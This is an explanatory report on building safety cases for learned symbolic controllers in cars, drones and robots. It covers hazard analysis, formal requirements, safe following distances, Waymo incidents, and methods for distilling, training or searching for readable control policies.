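# Safety assurance of learned symbolic controllers in vehicles, robots and critical infrastructure

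## What a learned symbolic controller is and why it needs a safety case

A controller is a rule that maps what a machine measures to what the machine does next. A thermostat, for example, uses a temperature reading to decide whether to switch a heater on or off. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm improves such a rule by trial and error, call the rule a policy. A learned symbolic controller is a decision tree, formula, set of rules or short program that an algorithm found by learning or automated search, with no neural network in the deployed rule. People can read it, and software can often prove things about it. Those properties make it attractive for road vehicles, robots, power grids and traffic signals, where a wrong decision can hurt someone, but they do not settle whether the vehicle or the grid is safe. Engineers address that question in a safety case, a structured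 argument backed by evidence.

### A controller with four rules

Take a car that has to keep its distance from the car ahead. Suppose a learning algorithm has produced a small decision tree that uses two numbers: the gap in metres, and the closing speed, meaning how many metres the gap shrinks each second. The tree has four branches:

- gap under 10 m: brake hard, which takes 6 m/s off the car's speed every second;
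- gap of 10 to 40 m, closing speed above 3 m/s: brake gently, at 2 m/s every second;
- gap of 10 to 40 m, closing speed of 3 m/s or less: hold speed;
- gap over 40 m: accelerate gently.

A radar and its software estimate the gap and the closing speed. The tree receives these figures, which make up the state estimate, rather than the true values. The car then brakes or accelerates, which changes the gap, and the tree makes a new decision from the new estimate. The controller and the physical system it acts on form a closed loop, in which each affects the other at every step.

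These rules are simple enough that anyone can work out by hand what the loop will do. If the car ahead holds a steady speed and the brakes respond at once, braking at a rate *a* over a distance *s* lowers the square of the closing speed by 2*as*. Gentle braking from 40 m to 10 m therefore lowers it by 2 × 2 × 30 = 120, and hard braking over the last 10 m lowers it by another 2 × 6 × 10 = 120. The car avoids a collision if the square of its closing speed at 40 m is at most 240, so the limit is about 15.5 m/s. At 15 m/s, it stops closing with 1.25 m to spare.

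### Trees, formulas, rule sets and programs

In a tree, exactly one branch applies to any pair of readings. A formula calculates the action with a single expression, such as acceleration = 0.05 × (gap − 30) − 0.4 × closing speed, and its output changes smoothly instead of jumping as the tree's does. A rule set is a list of if-then statements. Several rules or none may apply to the same readings, so it also needs a way to choose between rules and a default action. A program can add memory. For example, it can brake after three successively smaller gap readings and continue until the gap exceeds 30 m. Memory makes a controller more capable and harder to check, because the same readings can lead to different actions.

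A neural network could also do this job by passing the two readings through layers containing, in many cases, thousands or millions of learned weights. No single weight would correspond to a condition such as "gap under 10 m". Specialised software can prove some properties of such networks, but nobody could do the calculation above by reading the weights. A car with a symbolic controller may still use a neural network elsewhere, most often to turn camera images into a state estimate. The tree may also have been trained to copy a neural network's decisions, a method known as distillation.

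Learned rules can look identical to rules an engineer wrote, which makes the difference between them easier to miss. An engineer who writes "10 m" can point to the requirement and the braking calculation behind the number. The learned tree contains the same number because it scored well on the training data, and any justification based on braking distance has to come afterwards.

### What a safety case contains

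*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the standard safety engineering definition of a safety case, "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which makes a convincing case that a system is safe for one stated use in one stated environment. A safety case has four parts. For the car, the *claim* might be that it will not run into the vehicle ahead when closing at 15 m/s or less. The *context* is a dry motorway and brakes in working order. The *evidence* would include the braking calculation, track tests of the brakes and a comparison of radar readings with measured gaps. The *argument* explains why this evidence supports the claim, and most discoveries come from working out that explanation. The braking calculation leaves 1.25 m to spare, so the radar evidence has to show that readings are never more than 1.25 m too long. The calculation also assumes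 that the car ahead holds a steady speed, but motorway traffic brakes, so the claim as it stands is broader than the evidence.

Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, and car makers, hospitals and operators of high-rise buildings have since adopted it. In several industries, a regulator grants permission to operate only after accepting one. Feakins and colleagues insist that a safety case must accompany a system from the start of development until its retirement. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with tests forming only one part of the argument. They also warn of "paper safety", where the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Readable controllers are open to this risk because four tidy rules can look like a finished safety argument.

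### Why readable rules still need one

The thresholds of 10 m, 40 m and 3 m/s came from samples or from a simulator. If that simulator contained only flowing traffic, with closing speeds up to 15 m/s, the tree would have had no collisions in it. But if the car reaches the 40 m mark at 20 m/s (72 km/h) behind a stationary queue, it hits the last car at about 12.6 m/s, by the same calculation. The 15.5 m/s limit appears nowhere in the rules, so someone has to think of the queue and do the calculation.

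Rules can also match their training data for the wrong reasons. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, tested whether joining symbolic reasoning to a neural network gives more assurance than a network alone. Their hybrid systems passed the output of a recognition network to a symbolic program, such as one that adds handwritten digits. They compared these with purely neural systems that used the same recognition network but a neural reasoning stage. The hybrids did better where the task had known arithmetic operations and many inputs, but "not across the board". Some hybrids had learned shortcuts, reaching right answers through wrong intermediate concepts. These were as accurate as the purely neural systems but easier to fool with deliberately altered inputs. The symbolic layer did help people spot the shortcuts.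 The tests covered image and sound recognition, not control of a machine, so they apply to controllers only by analogy.

Safety also depends on the physical half of the control loop. If a wet road cuts the deceleration from hard braking from 6 m/s² to 3 m/s², the car that closes at 15 m/s and used to stop with 1.25 m to spare hits the car ahead at 6.7 m/s, even though every rule operated as written. Checking the tree alone could not reveal this, since the tree has not changed. Zheng, Ruchkin and Kang (2026) likewise argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that, for cars and drones that carry large neural models, engineers should assure the whole system rather than the model alone. They still give symbolic descriptions an important role as the interface between learned components and formal proof.

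A wrong state estimate causes similar harm. If the car is back on the dry road but its radar reports every gap as 3 m longer than it is, both stages of braking start 3 m late, and the car closing at 15 m/s hits at about 4.6 m/s.

The drone example in *ScenicProver* (2025) shows how much a proof can help with this problem. A simulated quadrotor has to fly along a wall at a set distance while wind corrupts its position estimates and limits how well it follows commands. The paper proves properties of the controller, and of the filter that smooths its sensor readings, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Together with statements about the other components, the proofs imply that the drone stays in its corridor whenever a list of rated conditions holds. Scenes outside those conditions required simulated flights. Combined with the proofs, eight hours of simulation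 showed with 99.9% confidence that the drone stays in the corridor at least 99.81% of the time. Testing the whole drone without any proofs gave 99.61%. The proofs therefore roughly halved the upper bound on time outside the corridor, from 0.39% to 0.19%. The remaining 0.19% relates to conditions that no proof about the controller covers, and all these figures are for simulated wind.

The requirement itself can also be incomplete. Suppose another driver cuts in 9 m ahead of the car and is pulling away. The first branch of the tree checks only the gap, so the car brakes hard. It meets the requirement not to hit the vehicle ahead, but the truck behind may run into it. A proof that the tree meets its requirement would still succeed, because the requirement covers only the vehicle ahead. Rules written by engineers have the same weakness. The remedy is to search systematically for hazards, meaning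 states of the system that can lead to harm, starting with the road and traffic and turning to the controller's rules later.

### DARPA's programme

The most prominent attempt to make learning systems trustworthy with symbolic methods is Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Announcing it in June 2022, DARPA (2022) argued that machine learning was opaque and fragile, while traditional symbolic systems could be assured but coped badly with real-world uncertainty. It wanted algorithms that combine the two.

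The full call for proposals, DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), makes the better case for the idea. Engineers usually repair a fault found in testing a neural network by retraining it, which does not guarantee that the fault disappears. A fallback controller can keep the machine safe, but if it takes over too often the machine never finishes its mission. Symbolic rules are easier to repair. In the four-rule tree, raising the 40 m threshold to 85 m lets the car stop behind the stationary queue with 1.7 m to spare. This change also makes the car hang back in ordinary traffic, which makes the cut-in described above more likely, so even a readable repair needs checking. DARPA cited as grounds for confidence a 2020 prototype by Anderson and colleagues, which learned control policies as small, verifiable programs and had no crashes in an environment it had not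 met in training.

DARPA required evidence of trustworthiness even for symbolic systems. It defined a trustworthy system as one that withstands disturbances and deliberate attack, is supported by a framework that combines different kinds of evidence about safety and risk, and behaves predictably against a specification. One group of teams was to separate an "assured region" of behaviour from regions without assurance. For the car, closing speeds up to 15.5 m/s on a dry road would be an assured region. A red team was to attack the resulting claims. In the test mission, a drone was to survey a dense city without human help. The agency aimed for a tenfold improvement over existing baselines and a performance loss below 5% when evaluators changed the scene. The work was planned to start in January 2023 and run for 48 months, beginning in simulation and ending with live exercises.

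DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) lists the teams, including Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Vanderbilt and Monash universities, with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory as evaluator. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) describes the simulator the teams used. It supplied more than 9,000 variations of search missions in a suburban neighbourhood for the first evaluation. The simulator gave teams working only on flight decisions the target's true position once the drone had the target in camera view. This was a sensible way to begin, but it left part of the problem of wrong inputs untested. In 2024, live flights were still future work.

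*NEUSIS* (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from Monash that searches a simulated neighbourhood for described cars, such as a red sedan, within five minutes. It located 61.8% of the targets to within 5 m, against 29.6% for a baseline made from existing components. Replacing only the baseline's planner raised its score to 31.7%, replacing only its perception raised it to 36.2%, and replacing both raised it to 40.3%. The rest of the gain came from adding a symbolic model of the world that accumulates uncertain sightings over time. This is good evidence that the combination performs better, but weak evidence about safety, since the main comparison measures detections and search times and leaves out collisions and entries into forbidden zones. The system also started with a correct map of the obstacles. Its planner relies on standard search algorithms that people wrote,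 so it is not a learned symbolic controller in the strict sense.

Vanderbilt University's team, one of those funded, expects neuro-symbolic methods to improve safety and verifiability, but acknowledges on its project page, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, that such claims "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples". The programme's budget rose from $9.6 million in fiscal 2023 to $19 million in 2025, then fell to $4 million in the request for 2026, according to Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025). Its analyst interprets the drop as an administrative move and, probably, a sign that the programme is close to completion.

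### Present use

Engineers have long used hand-written symbolic controllers, such as condition-based rules and state machines, to make decisions in autonomous systems, as DARPA's call acknowledges. But controllers that an algorithm learned and then expressed in symbolic form are still mainly a research subject, and much of the evidence for them comes from simulators.

DARPA has started a successor effort on the underlying problem. Grosof (2026) presented it in February 2026 in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, and judged that rule-based methods give high assurance but cannot yet be applied widely to machine learning. In CLARA, assurance means that software can prove each output correct and that people can follow the proof. A safety case has to establish more, because the car on the wet road would still crash even if a computer proved that every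 output of the four-rule tree followed from its rules.

Autonomous machines in general face the same difficulty outside the simulator. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares the assurance evidence for several of them. For a robot arm that grasps space debris, the engineers had formal requirements, proofs, runtime monitoring and fault-injection results, but moving from simulation to hardware remained an open problem. In the nuclear industry, where safety cases began, how to demonstrate acceptable assurance for autonomous inspection robots is still an open problem.

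## Stating the operating conditions, hazards and safety requirements

The claim in the safety case for the four-rule car was broader than its evidence. Engineers try to prevent this by deciding, before they examine the controller, what they have to show. They state the conditions in which the car may drive, list the hazards, and turn each hazard into a requirement that software can check.

### The operating domain

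The operating domain, which car makers call the operational design domain, is the set of stated conditions under which a system may run. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, explains that the March 2026 draft of the rules required manufacturers to describe the domain by its geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists a standard vocabulary for these descriptions among the topics that the UN working group left for later.

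A first draft of the operating conditions for the four-rule car might specify motorways, a dry road, working brakes and a closing speed of up to 15 m/s. A map shows the road type and a sensor can detect rain, so the car can tell when either of those conditions ends. The limit on closing speed is harder to keep. A car that meets a stationary queue at 20 m/s is closing at 20 m/s, and by then it cannot get back within its operating conditions. The engineer can guarantee the limit only through something the car controls, such as its own speed. Capping that at 15 m/s (54 km/h) would be enough, but a car that slow is a danger on a motorway, so it would be better to change the controller's rules.

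Tests can also set the operating limits. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) analysed a simulated delivery drone with a neural controller that had to fly around a tree. The drone succeeded every time in still air and in a 2.25 m/s breeze, 95% of the time at 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s, so the paper limits it to winds of up to 4.5 m/s. That limit is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. At about 20 flights per condition, 95% means one failure, which is compatible with a true failure rate of one in five. The paper also counted flights as successes if the drone hit nothing, although even in still air it flew closer to the tree than the 0.25 m minimum set by the paper's own safety constraint.

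Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, write that many autonomous systems work in environments that nobody can fully specify and that can change over time. A domain description must therefore also state what the car should do when it is outside that domain.

### From losses to unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis that treats accidents as failures of control, so it also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) starts from losses, meaning anything the people involved find unacceptable. For the car these include injury, damage to vehicles and failure to complete the journey. A hazard is then a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. "Brake failure" does not qualify, because it is one possible cause of a hazard, and a stationary queue belongs to the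 environment. A suitable first entry is:

- H-1: the car is too close to the vehicle ahead to avoid hitting it.

Inverting the hazard gives the constraint: the car must keep enough distance from the vehicle ahead to avoid hitting it.

Next, the analyst draws the control loop, in which the tree sends commands to the brakes and engine and receives radar readings. Each command can be unsafe in four ways, which the table shows for "brake hard" (6 m/s²).

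| How the command can be unsafe | Example for the four-rule car | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The car closes on a stationary queue at 20 m/s with 35 m left, and the tree brakes only gently | Brake hard once the gap is down to the square of the closing speed divided by 12, plus a margin |
| Given when harmful | Another car cuts in 9 m ahead and pulls away, and the tree brakes hard in front of a truck | Do not brake hard while the gap is growing |
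| Too early or too late | After closing at 15 m/s from 40 m, the car starts to brake hard 0.2 s after the gap reaches 10 m | Start within 0.15 s |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | One false radar reading above 10 m ends the hard braking while the car is still closing | Keep braking hard until the gap stops shrinking |

The numbers come from the earlier braking calculation, where a delay of 0.2 s uses up the car's spare 1.25 m. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives a sentence template for each row, such as "the controller shall not provide this command when" a stated condition holds.

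The command in the second row, braking for a car that is pulling away, is dangerous but has no connection to H-1, because it does not bring the two cars any closer. The handbook treats an unsafe command that matches no listed hazard as a sign that the list is incomplete. The analyst therefore adds H-2: the car slows so abruptly that the vehicle behind cannot avoid hitting it.

As the handbook says, the four types of unsafe command are provably complete, but the analyst still has to think of specific cases such as the queue, the truck and the false reading. The last step of the method is to ask why each unsafe command might occur. A readable controller saves work at this step, because anyone can find the branch that brakes for the car that cuts in. Senczyszyn and colleagues could not look up a rule in their neural controller, so they split the mission into phases, flew each one under disturbances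 and inferred the causes from the flight paths.

### Requirements that software can check

"Enough distance" is still too vague for a computer to check. Most checkable requirements build on two basic types of property. A safety property requires the system to stay out of a set of bad states *B*, so the state *x*ₖ at step *k* must lie outside *B* for every *k*. For the car, *B* contains all states in which the gap is zero. A reach property requires the system to arrive at a goal within *n* steps, so *x*ₖ must lie in the goal set *G* for at least one *k* up to *n*. Suppose the tree makes a decision every 0.1 s and the goal is to stop closing on the vehicle ahead. From 40 m and 15 m/s the car needs 4.1 s, or 41 steps, so it meets the requirement for *n* = 50 but not for *n* = 40.

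A useful specification normally needs both types, because a car required only to avoid collisions could stay parked, and one required only to arrive on time may hit something on the way. Without the step limit, no test run could show that the car had failed to reach the goal, since it might still do so later.

Signal temporal logic is a language for writing such properties about quantities that change over time. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe its parts. The simplest statements compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and "and", "or", "not" and "implies" (⇒) combine them. Operators for time then add "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until", each with an interval in seconds. The timing requirement from the table becomes:

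□[0, 60] ( (gap < 10 and closing speed > 0) ⇒ ◇[0, 0.15] (braking ≥ 6) )

The formula means that, during the next 60 seconds, whenever the gap is under 10 m and shrinking, the car is braking at 6 m/s² or more at some moment in the following 0.15 seconds.

Writing the requirement this precisely also makes its defects easier to find. A car that tapped its brakes every 0.15 seconds would satisfy the formula and still crash. The engineer can rule this out by using "until" to require the car to keep braking at 6 m/s² until the closing speed is zero.

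The logic also gives each run a score, called its robustness, which measures how much the run meets or misses the requirement by. For "the gap is always at least 1 m", the score is the smallest gap in the run, in metres, minus 1. The car that stops with a gap of 1.25 m scores 0.25, and a collision scores −1. A search program can use these scores to move from near misses towards crashes. Engineers can also try to prove that the controller satisfies the same formula, or have a runtime monitor check it during the drive.

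### A safe following distance

The formula above contains the learned threshold of 10 m, which nobody has yet justified. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) instead derive a distance from stated assumptions. The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It expresses the legal duty to take reasonable care as mathematical rules, the first of which is not to hit anyone from behind.

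The worst case for the rear car goes as follows. The car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as the model assumes it can. The rear car takes a time *t* to respond and may even be accelerating during that time. Then it brakes, perhaps less sharply than the car ahead, until both have stopped. The gap has to cover the difference between the two stopping distances:

d = v_r·t + a·t²/2 + (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

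Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time, b_min is the least braking the rear car will apply, and b_max is the hardest braking assumed for the front car. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Let both cars drive at 20 m/s, with *t* = 0.5 s, *a* = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 m before it responds and 57.8 m while braking. The front car covers 25 m. The safe distance is therefore about 43 m, but it changes a great deal with the assumptions:

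| Assumptions, both cars at 20 m/s | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| *t* = 0.5 s, b_min = 4, b_max = 8 | 43 m |
| *t* = 1 s, otherwise the same | 63 m |
| b_min = 6, otherwise as in the first row | 24 m |
| b_min = 3, otherwise as in the first row | 62 m |
| b_max without limit, otherwise as in the first row | 68 m |

The four-rule car brakes at 6 m/s² on a dry road and 3 m/s² on a wet one. If the engineer leaves b_max at 8 m/s², rain raises the car's safe distance from 24 m to 62 m, so the engineer has to state the operating domain first.

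The four-rule tree does not meet even the requirement in the most favourable row. When both cars travel at the same speed, the tree holds its speed at any gap from 10 to 40 m. If the gap is 15 m and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the tree first holds its speed, then brakes gently, then hard, and its car hits the one ahead at about 10 m/s, even if the brakes respond at once. Moving the thresholds would only partly fix this, because the RSS distance depends on the speeds of both cars, while the tree receives only their difference. With b_min = 6, two cars at 20 m/s need 24 m between them and two cars at 30 m/s need 42 m, but the tree receives a closing speed of zero in both cases. Either the controller needs its own car's speed as a third input, or its rules must assume the highest speed in the operating domain.

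Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car which responds properly will never hit the car ahead, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the distance rules. Both results depend on assumed values, such as how hard the car ahead can brake, which the rear car cannot know. If the rear car keeps 24 m on the assumption that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s², but that car brakes at 10 m/s², the safe distance would have been 29 m and the guarantee no longer applies. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulators should set these values, because setting them means deciding what drivers may assume about each other.

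RSS also makes the rear driver alone responsible for the gap, which keeps the rules from contradicting each other. If a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, that duty could conflict with its duty to brake for the car in front. As a result, the distance rule does not address H-2. A car that brakes sharply in front of a truck has not broken any rule about following distance, because the truck driver was responsible for the gap.

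### Too little caution and too much

In April 2026 an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Waymo recalled up to 3,791 vehicles. On faster roads the car "may slow but not stop", according to the recall papers quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). In STPA's terms, the command to stop was missing when needed. The car had already detected the water, so a better flood detector would not have been enough. Until it had a better rule, Waymo narrowed the operating domain by tightening its weather limits and updating its maps (NHTSA, 2026).

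Seven months later, several Waymo robotaxis could not cope with flooded streets during a storm in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A requirement to stop at deep water is right for the car, but a second requirement is needed for where it stops and how it gets out of the way.

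Excessive caution also reduces the flow of ordinary traffic. The 68 m gap in the last row of the distance table assumes that every car ahead could stop instantly. If cars are 5 m long and all keep exactly the required gap at 20 m/s, a lane carries fewer than 1,000 cars an hour with a 68 m gap, compared with about 1,500 with a 43 m gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a car may change lanes only if no other driver has to adjust. In dense traffic, that car would seldom find a gap, and it would hold up everyone behind it while it waited.

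Requirements can also compete. Another Waymo recall in 2026 concerned construction zones on freeways, and its remedy included software that "more appropriately" ranks them against other hazards there, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). If the requirements list hazards without ranking them, the person or algorithm that writes the controller decides the ranking.

### The San Francisco power cut

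On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote staff member to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. This system is not a learned symbolic controller, but the waiting rule is as short and readable as any branch of a decision tree. It is a good rule for one car at one dark junction.

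Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars stopped at junctions while they waited for confirmation, which added to the congestion.

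In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. There were no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, some of them due to ordinary congestion rather than dark signals. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

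Fleet size matters even when every car follows the same rule, as an example with invented numbers shows. Ten staff who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 requests a minute. If every car sends one request every ten minutes, 100 cars send 10 a minute and hardly wait. With 800 cars, 80 requests arrive each minute, and the queue at first grows by 60 a minute.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and that others got in the way of fire crews and buses. The agency counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, against six on the previous Saturday, but concedes that it cannot cleanly separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut using its records. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking other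 robotaxis, creating a jam that is hard to clear if the operator treats each car as independent.

An STPA diagram has to show many cars sharing the same few staff to capture this problem. "Too late" then becomes an obvious entry for the command to proceed. The resulting requirement applies to the whole fleet, for example that no more than five cars in the city ever stand in a traffic lane waiting for an answer. No single car can check this, because it has no information about how many others are waiting.

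Waymo's fixes work at this level. An alert now goes off when requests about dark traffic signals spike, and staff can mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's rulemaking to address. San Francisco asked for mandatory emergency plans with stricter requirements for larger fleets.

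## Obtaining a controller that people and tools can check

The safe-distance requirement rules out the four-rule tree, because the tree does not receive its own car's speed. The engineer needs a new controller, and can choose a training method that produces one people can read and software can check. Such methods can copy a neural network into a tree, train a tree directly, or search for a program or a formula.

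### Copying a neural network into a tree

Decision trees are hard to train by trial and error because a small change to a threshold near the top can send many states down a different branch. A network is easier to train this way because a small change to its weights changes its output slightly, so the training algorithm can improve it in small steps. Distillation therefore trains a network first, as the teacher, and then fits a tree to the teacher's decisions.

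The best-known method of this kind is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current tree in the simulator and record the states it reaches. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the teacher runs instead.
2. Label each state with the action the teacher would take there, and add these examples to those from earlier rounds.
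3. Draw a new sample from the whole collection, picking states more often if a wrong action there would be costly.
4. Fit a new tree to that sample with a standard tree-learning algorithm.

After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best.

The first step matters because a tree that makes a small mistake soon reaches states the teacher would never have entered. The teacher's own runs would contain no examples of how to recover from those states.

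The third step weights each state *s* by *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*). *V*(*s*) is the total reward the teacher can expect from state *s* onwards, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total if it takes action *a* once and then continues as usual. The weight is therefore the reward the teacher can expect to lose by taking the worst action once. When a car follows another at a steady 30 m, one wrong command loses almost no reward, because the next decision can correct it. But if the car is closing at 10 m/s and hard braking would leave less than a metre to spare, one wrong command lasting 0.1 s causes a crash, so that state gets a large weight.

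Without these weights, the natural way to judge a copy is by how often it agrees with its teacher, which can be badly misleading. Suppose the teacher behaves like the four-rule tree and drives for an hour, making 36,000 decisions. Once in that hour it closes on a slower car at 15 m/s and has to brake hard for 1.7 seconds. A copy that brakes gently then, but is otherwise identical, disagrees with the teacher in 17 decisions. It agrees 99.95% of the time and hits the slower car at about 8 m/s. Bastani and colleagues prove that a policy with higher agreement can even perform worse than one with lower agreement. In their example, one policy matches the teacher in every state but one and earns nothing, while another differs in almost every state and earns nearly the full reward. An assessor who is given a high agreement figure should therefore ask for the figure in the most heavily weighted states.

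On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and final actions together) for a perfect score, and the same procedure without weights needed 7,967. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) did not reproduce this advantage in its Pong experiments, where weighted and unweighted trees of equal size performed about equally well. It limited tree size differently and allowed tests on the difference between two measurements, such as the paddle's height minus the ball's, which may explain the conflict. With these difference tests, trees with 64 nodes matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games, while trees that tested one measurement at a time fell well short. The trees with difference tests still failed to control two simulated walking and hopping robots.

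A copy's performance also depends on its teacher. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) compared VIPER with direct training, allowing each tree up to 16 leaves. In a navigation task where VIPER's teacher scored zero, VIPER also scored zero, while the directly trained tree scored 49. VIPER was clearly better on a pendulum task where it had a good teacher.

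### Training the tree itself

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, which trains a tree without a teacher. The tree makes ordinary yes-or-no decisions during each run. To adjust the thresholds, the algorithm treats each decision as a smooth curve so that it can find a direction for a small improvement. During training, a neural network estimates how good each state is, but engineers can discard it afterwards. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) explains that this approach can extend to any reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in such small steps.

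Direct training helps a safety case because the machine runs the same tree that earned the rewards in training. Distillation converts a network into a tree, and performance can drop in the conversion. On a pendulum task where scores closer to zero are better, a network scored −191, a tree trained directly with SYMPOL −323 and a distilled tree −854. SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes, against 292 for the distilled trees. But direct training does not always produce a usable controller. On a simulated spacecraft landing task, the network scored 241 and SYMPOL −57.

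Vos and Verwer's own method fits a new tree from scratch after every 10,000 simulated steps. It trains the new tree on the old tree's decisions, shifted towards the actions that turned out well. Each batch of steps has to be large, because the next tree loses anything the batch leaves out.

For very small trees, a computer can cover every possibility. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) fixes a list of allowed thresholds and starting states, then searches all trees up to a given size. The program skips trees that could not behave differently from one already tried. If the test is "gap at least 10 m" and the smallest gap that passed it was 12.3 m, then a threshold of 11 m or 12 m would give the same run. For a pole-balancing task, this reduced the number of trees to simulate from 2.2 million to 49,000. The search either finds the best tree within these limits or shows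 that no such tree does the job. No other route gives an assessor either result, although both apply only to the listed starting states and a simulator without randomness. Search time rises steeply as more thresholds are allowed. On one task, allowing 20 per input instead of 5 raised the average from 6 seconds to 446.

### Searching for programs

There are too many possible programs to try them all, so early methods narrowed the search by hand. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for programs that drive a simulated racing car. Their template let if-then conditions switch between PID controllers, the standard industrial formula that corrects an error using its present size, recent sum and rate of change. The search started from programs that imitated a neural network, the teacher. It then let the current program drive a lap,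 recorded what the teacher would have done in the states the program reached, and looked for a similar program that came closer to the teacher's actions. Without the template, or without the states from the program's own laps, the search found no program in twelve hours that could finish the race.

The programs were slower than their teacher networks, taking 61.6 seconds a lap instead of 54.3 on an easy track and 159 seconds instead of 110 on a harder one. But they handled new tracks and failing sensors much better. On four new tracks, the programs finished every race and the networks crashed every time. When two sensors failed half the time on the easy track, the network crashed after 21 m and the program after 1,976 m. The program that controls acceleration reads only 2 of the 29 sensors, so fewer sensor failures can affect it.

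Language models make the template unnecessary because they have learned what control code usually looks like. In a typical search, the model receives a task description and a few earlier programs, then writes a new version. A simulator scores it, and the best versions go into later prompts. Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) argue in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* that models are good at the structure of such code but poor at choosing its numbers. Their method replaces every number with a placeholder, and a separate optimiser tunes the values in the simulator. This raised the score for a simulated four-legged robot from 34 to 153, and every final program was under 35 lines long.

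The programs they print also show that tuning code to a simulator can leave flaws in it. One program, which catches a ball in a cup, checks whether the distance between the two is greater than −12.071. A distance is never negative, so the condition is always true. In the program for the four-legged robot, comments describe the same joints as hips in one place and knees in another. A third program adds random noise to every command, so the same readings can produce different actions. The simulator's score did not reward removing any of this. Conditions that cannot fail, thresholds outside the physical range and comments that contradict the code are signs that nobody has worked out why a program succeeds. An assessor who finds them can change the mass, friction or sensor delay in the simulator and see whether performance collapses.

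*Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-4o to write programs for the spacecraft landing task. Telling the model how earlier attempts had failed helped greatly. After about 45 requests, average reward was 67 with this information and below 10 for two methods without it. After 200 requests, the best program had 59 lines and landed successfully 70% of the time, against 60% for a neural network, but its average reward was only 144 against the network's 214. A successful landing scores at least 200, so the program's failures must have averaged 12 or less. The network's failures were much milder, which matters more for a safety case than the program's extra landings. If the success rates come from the ten episodes that the paper used to score each program, the program's lead is a single landing.

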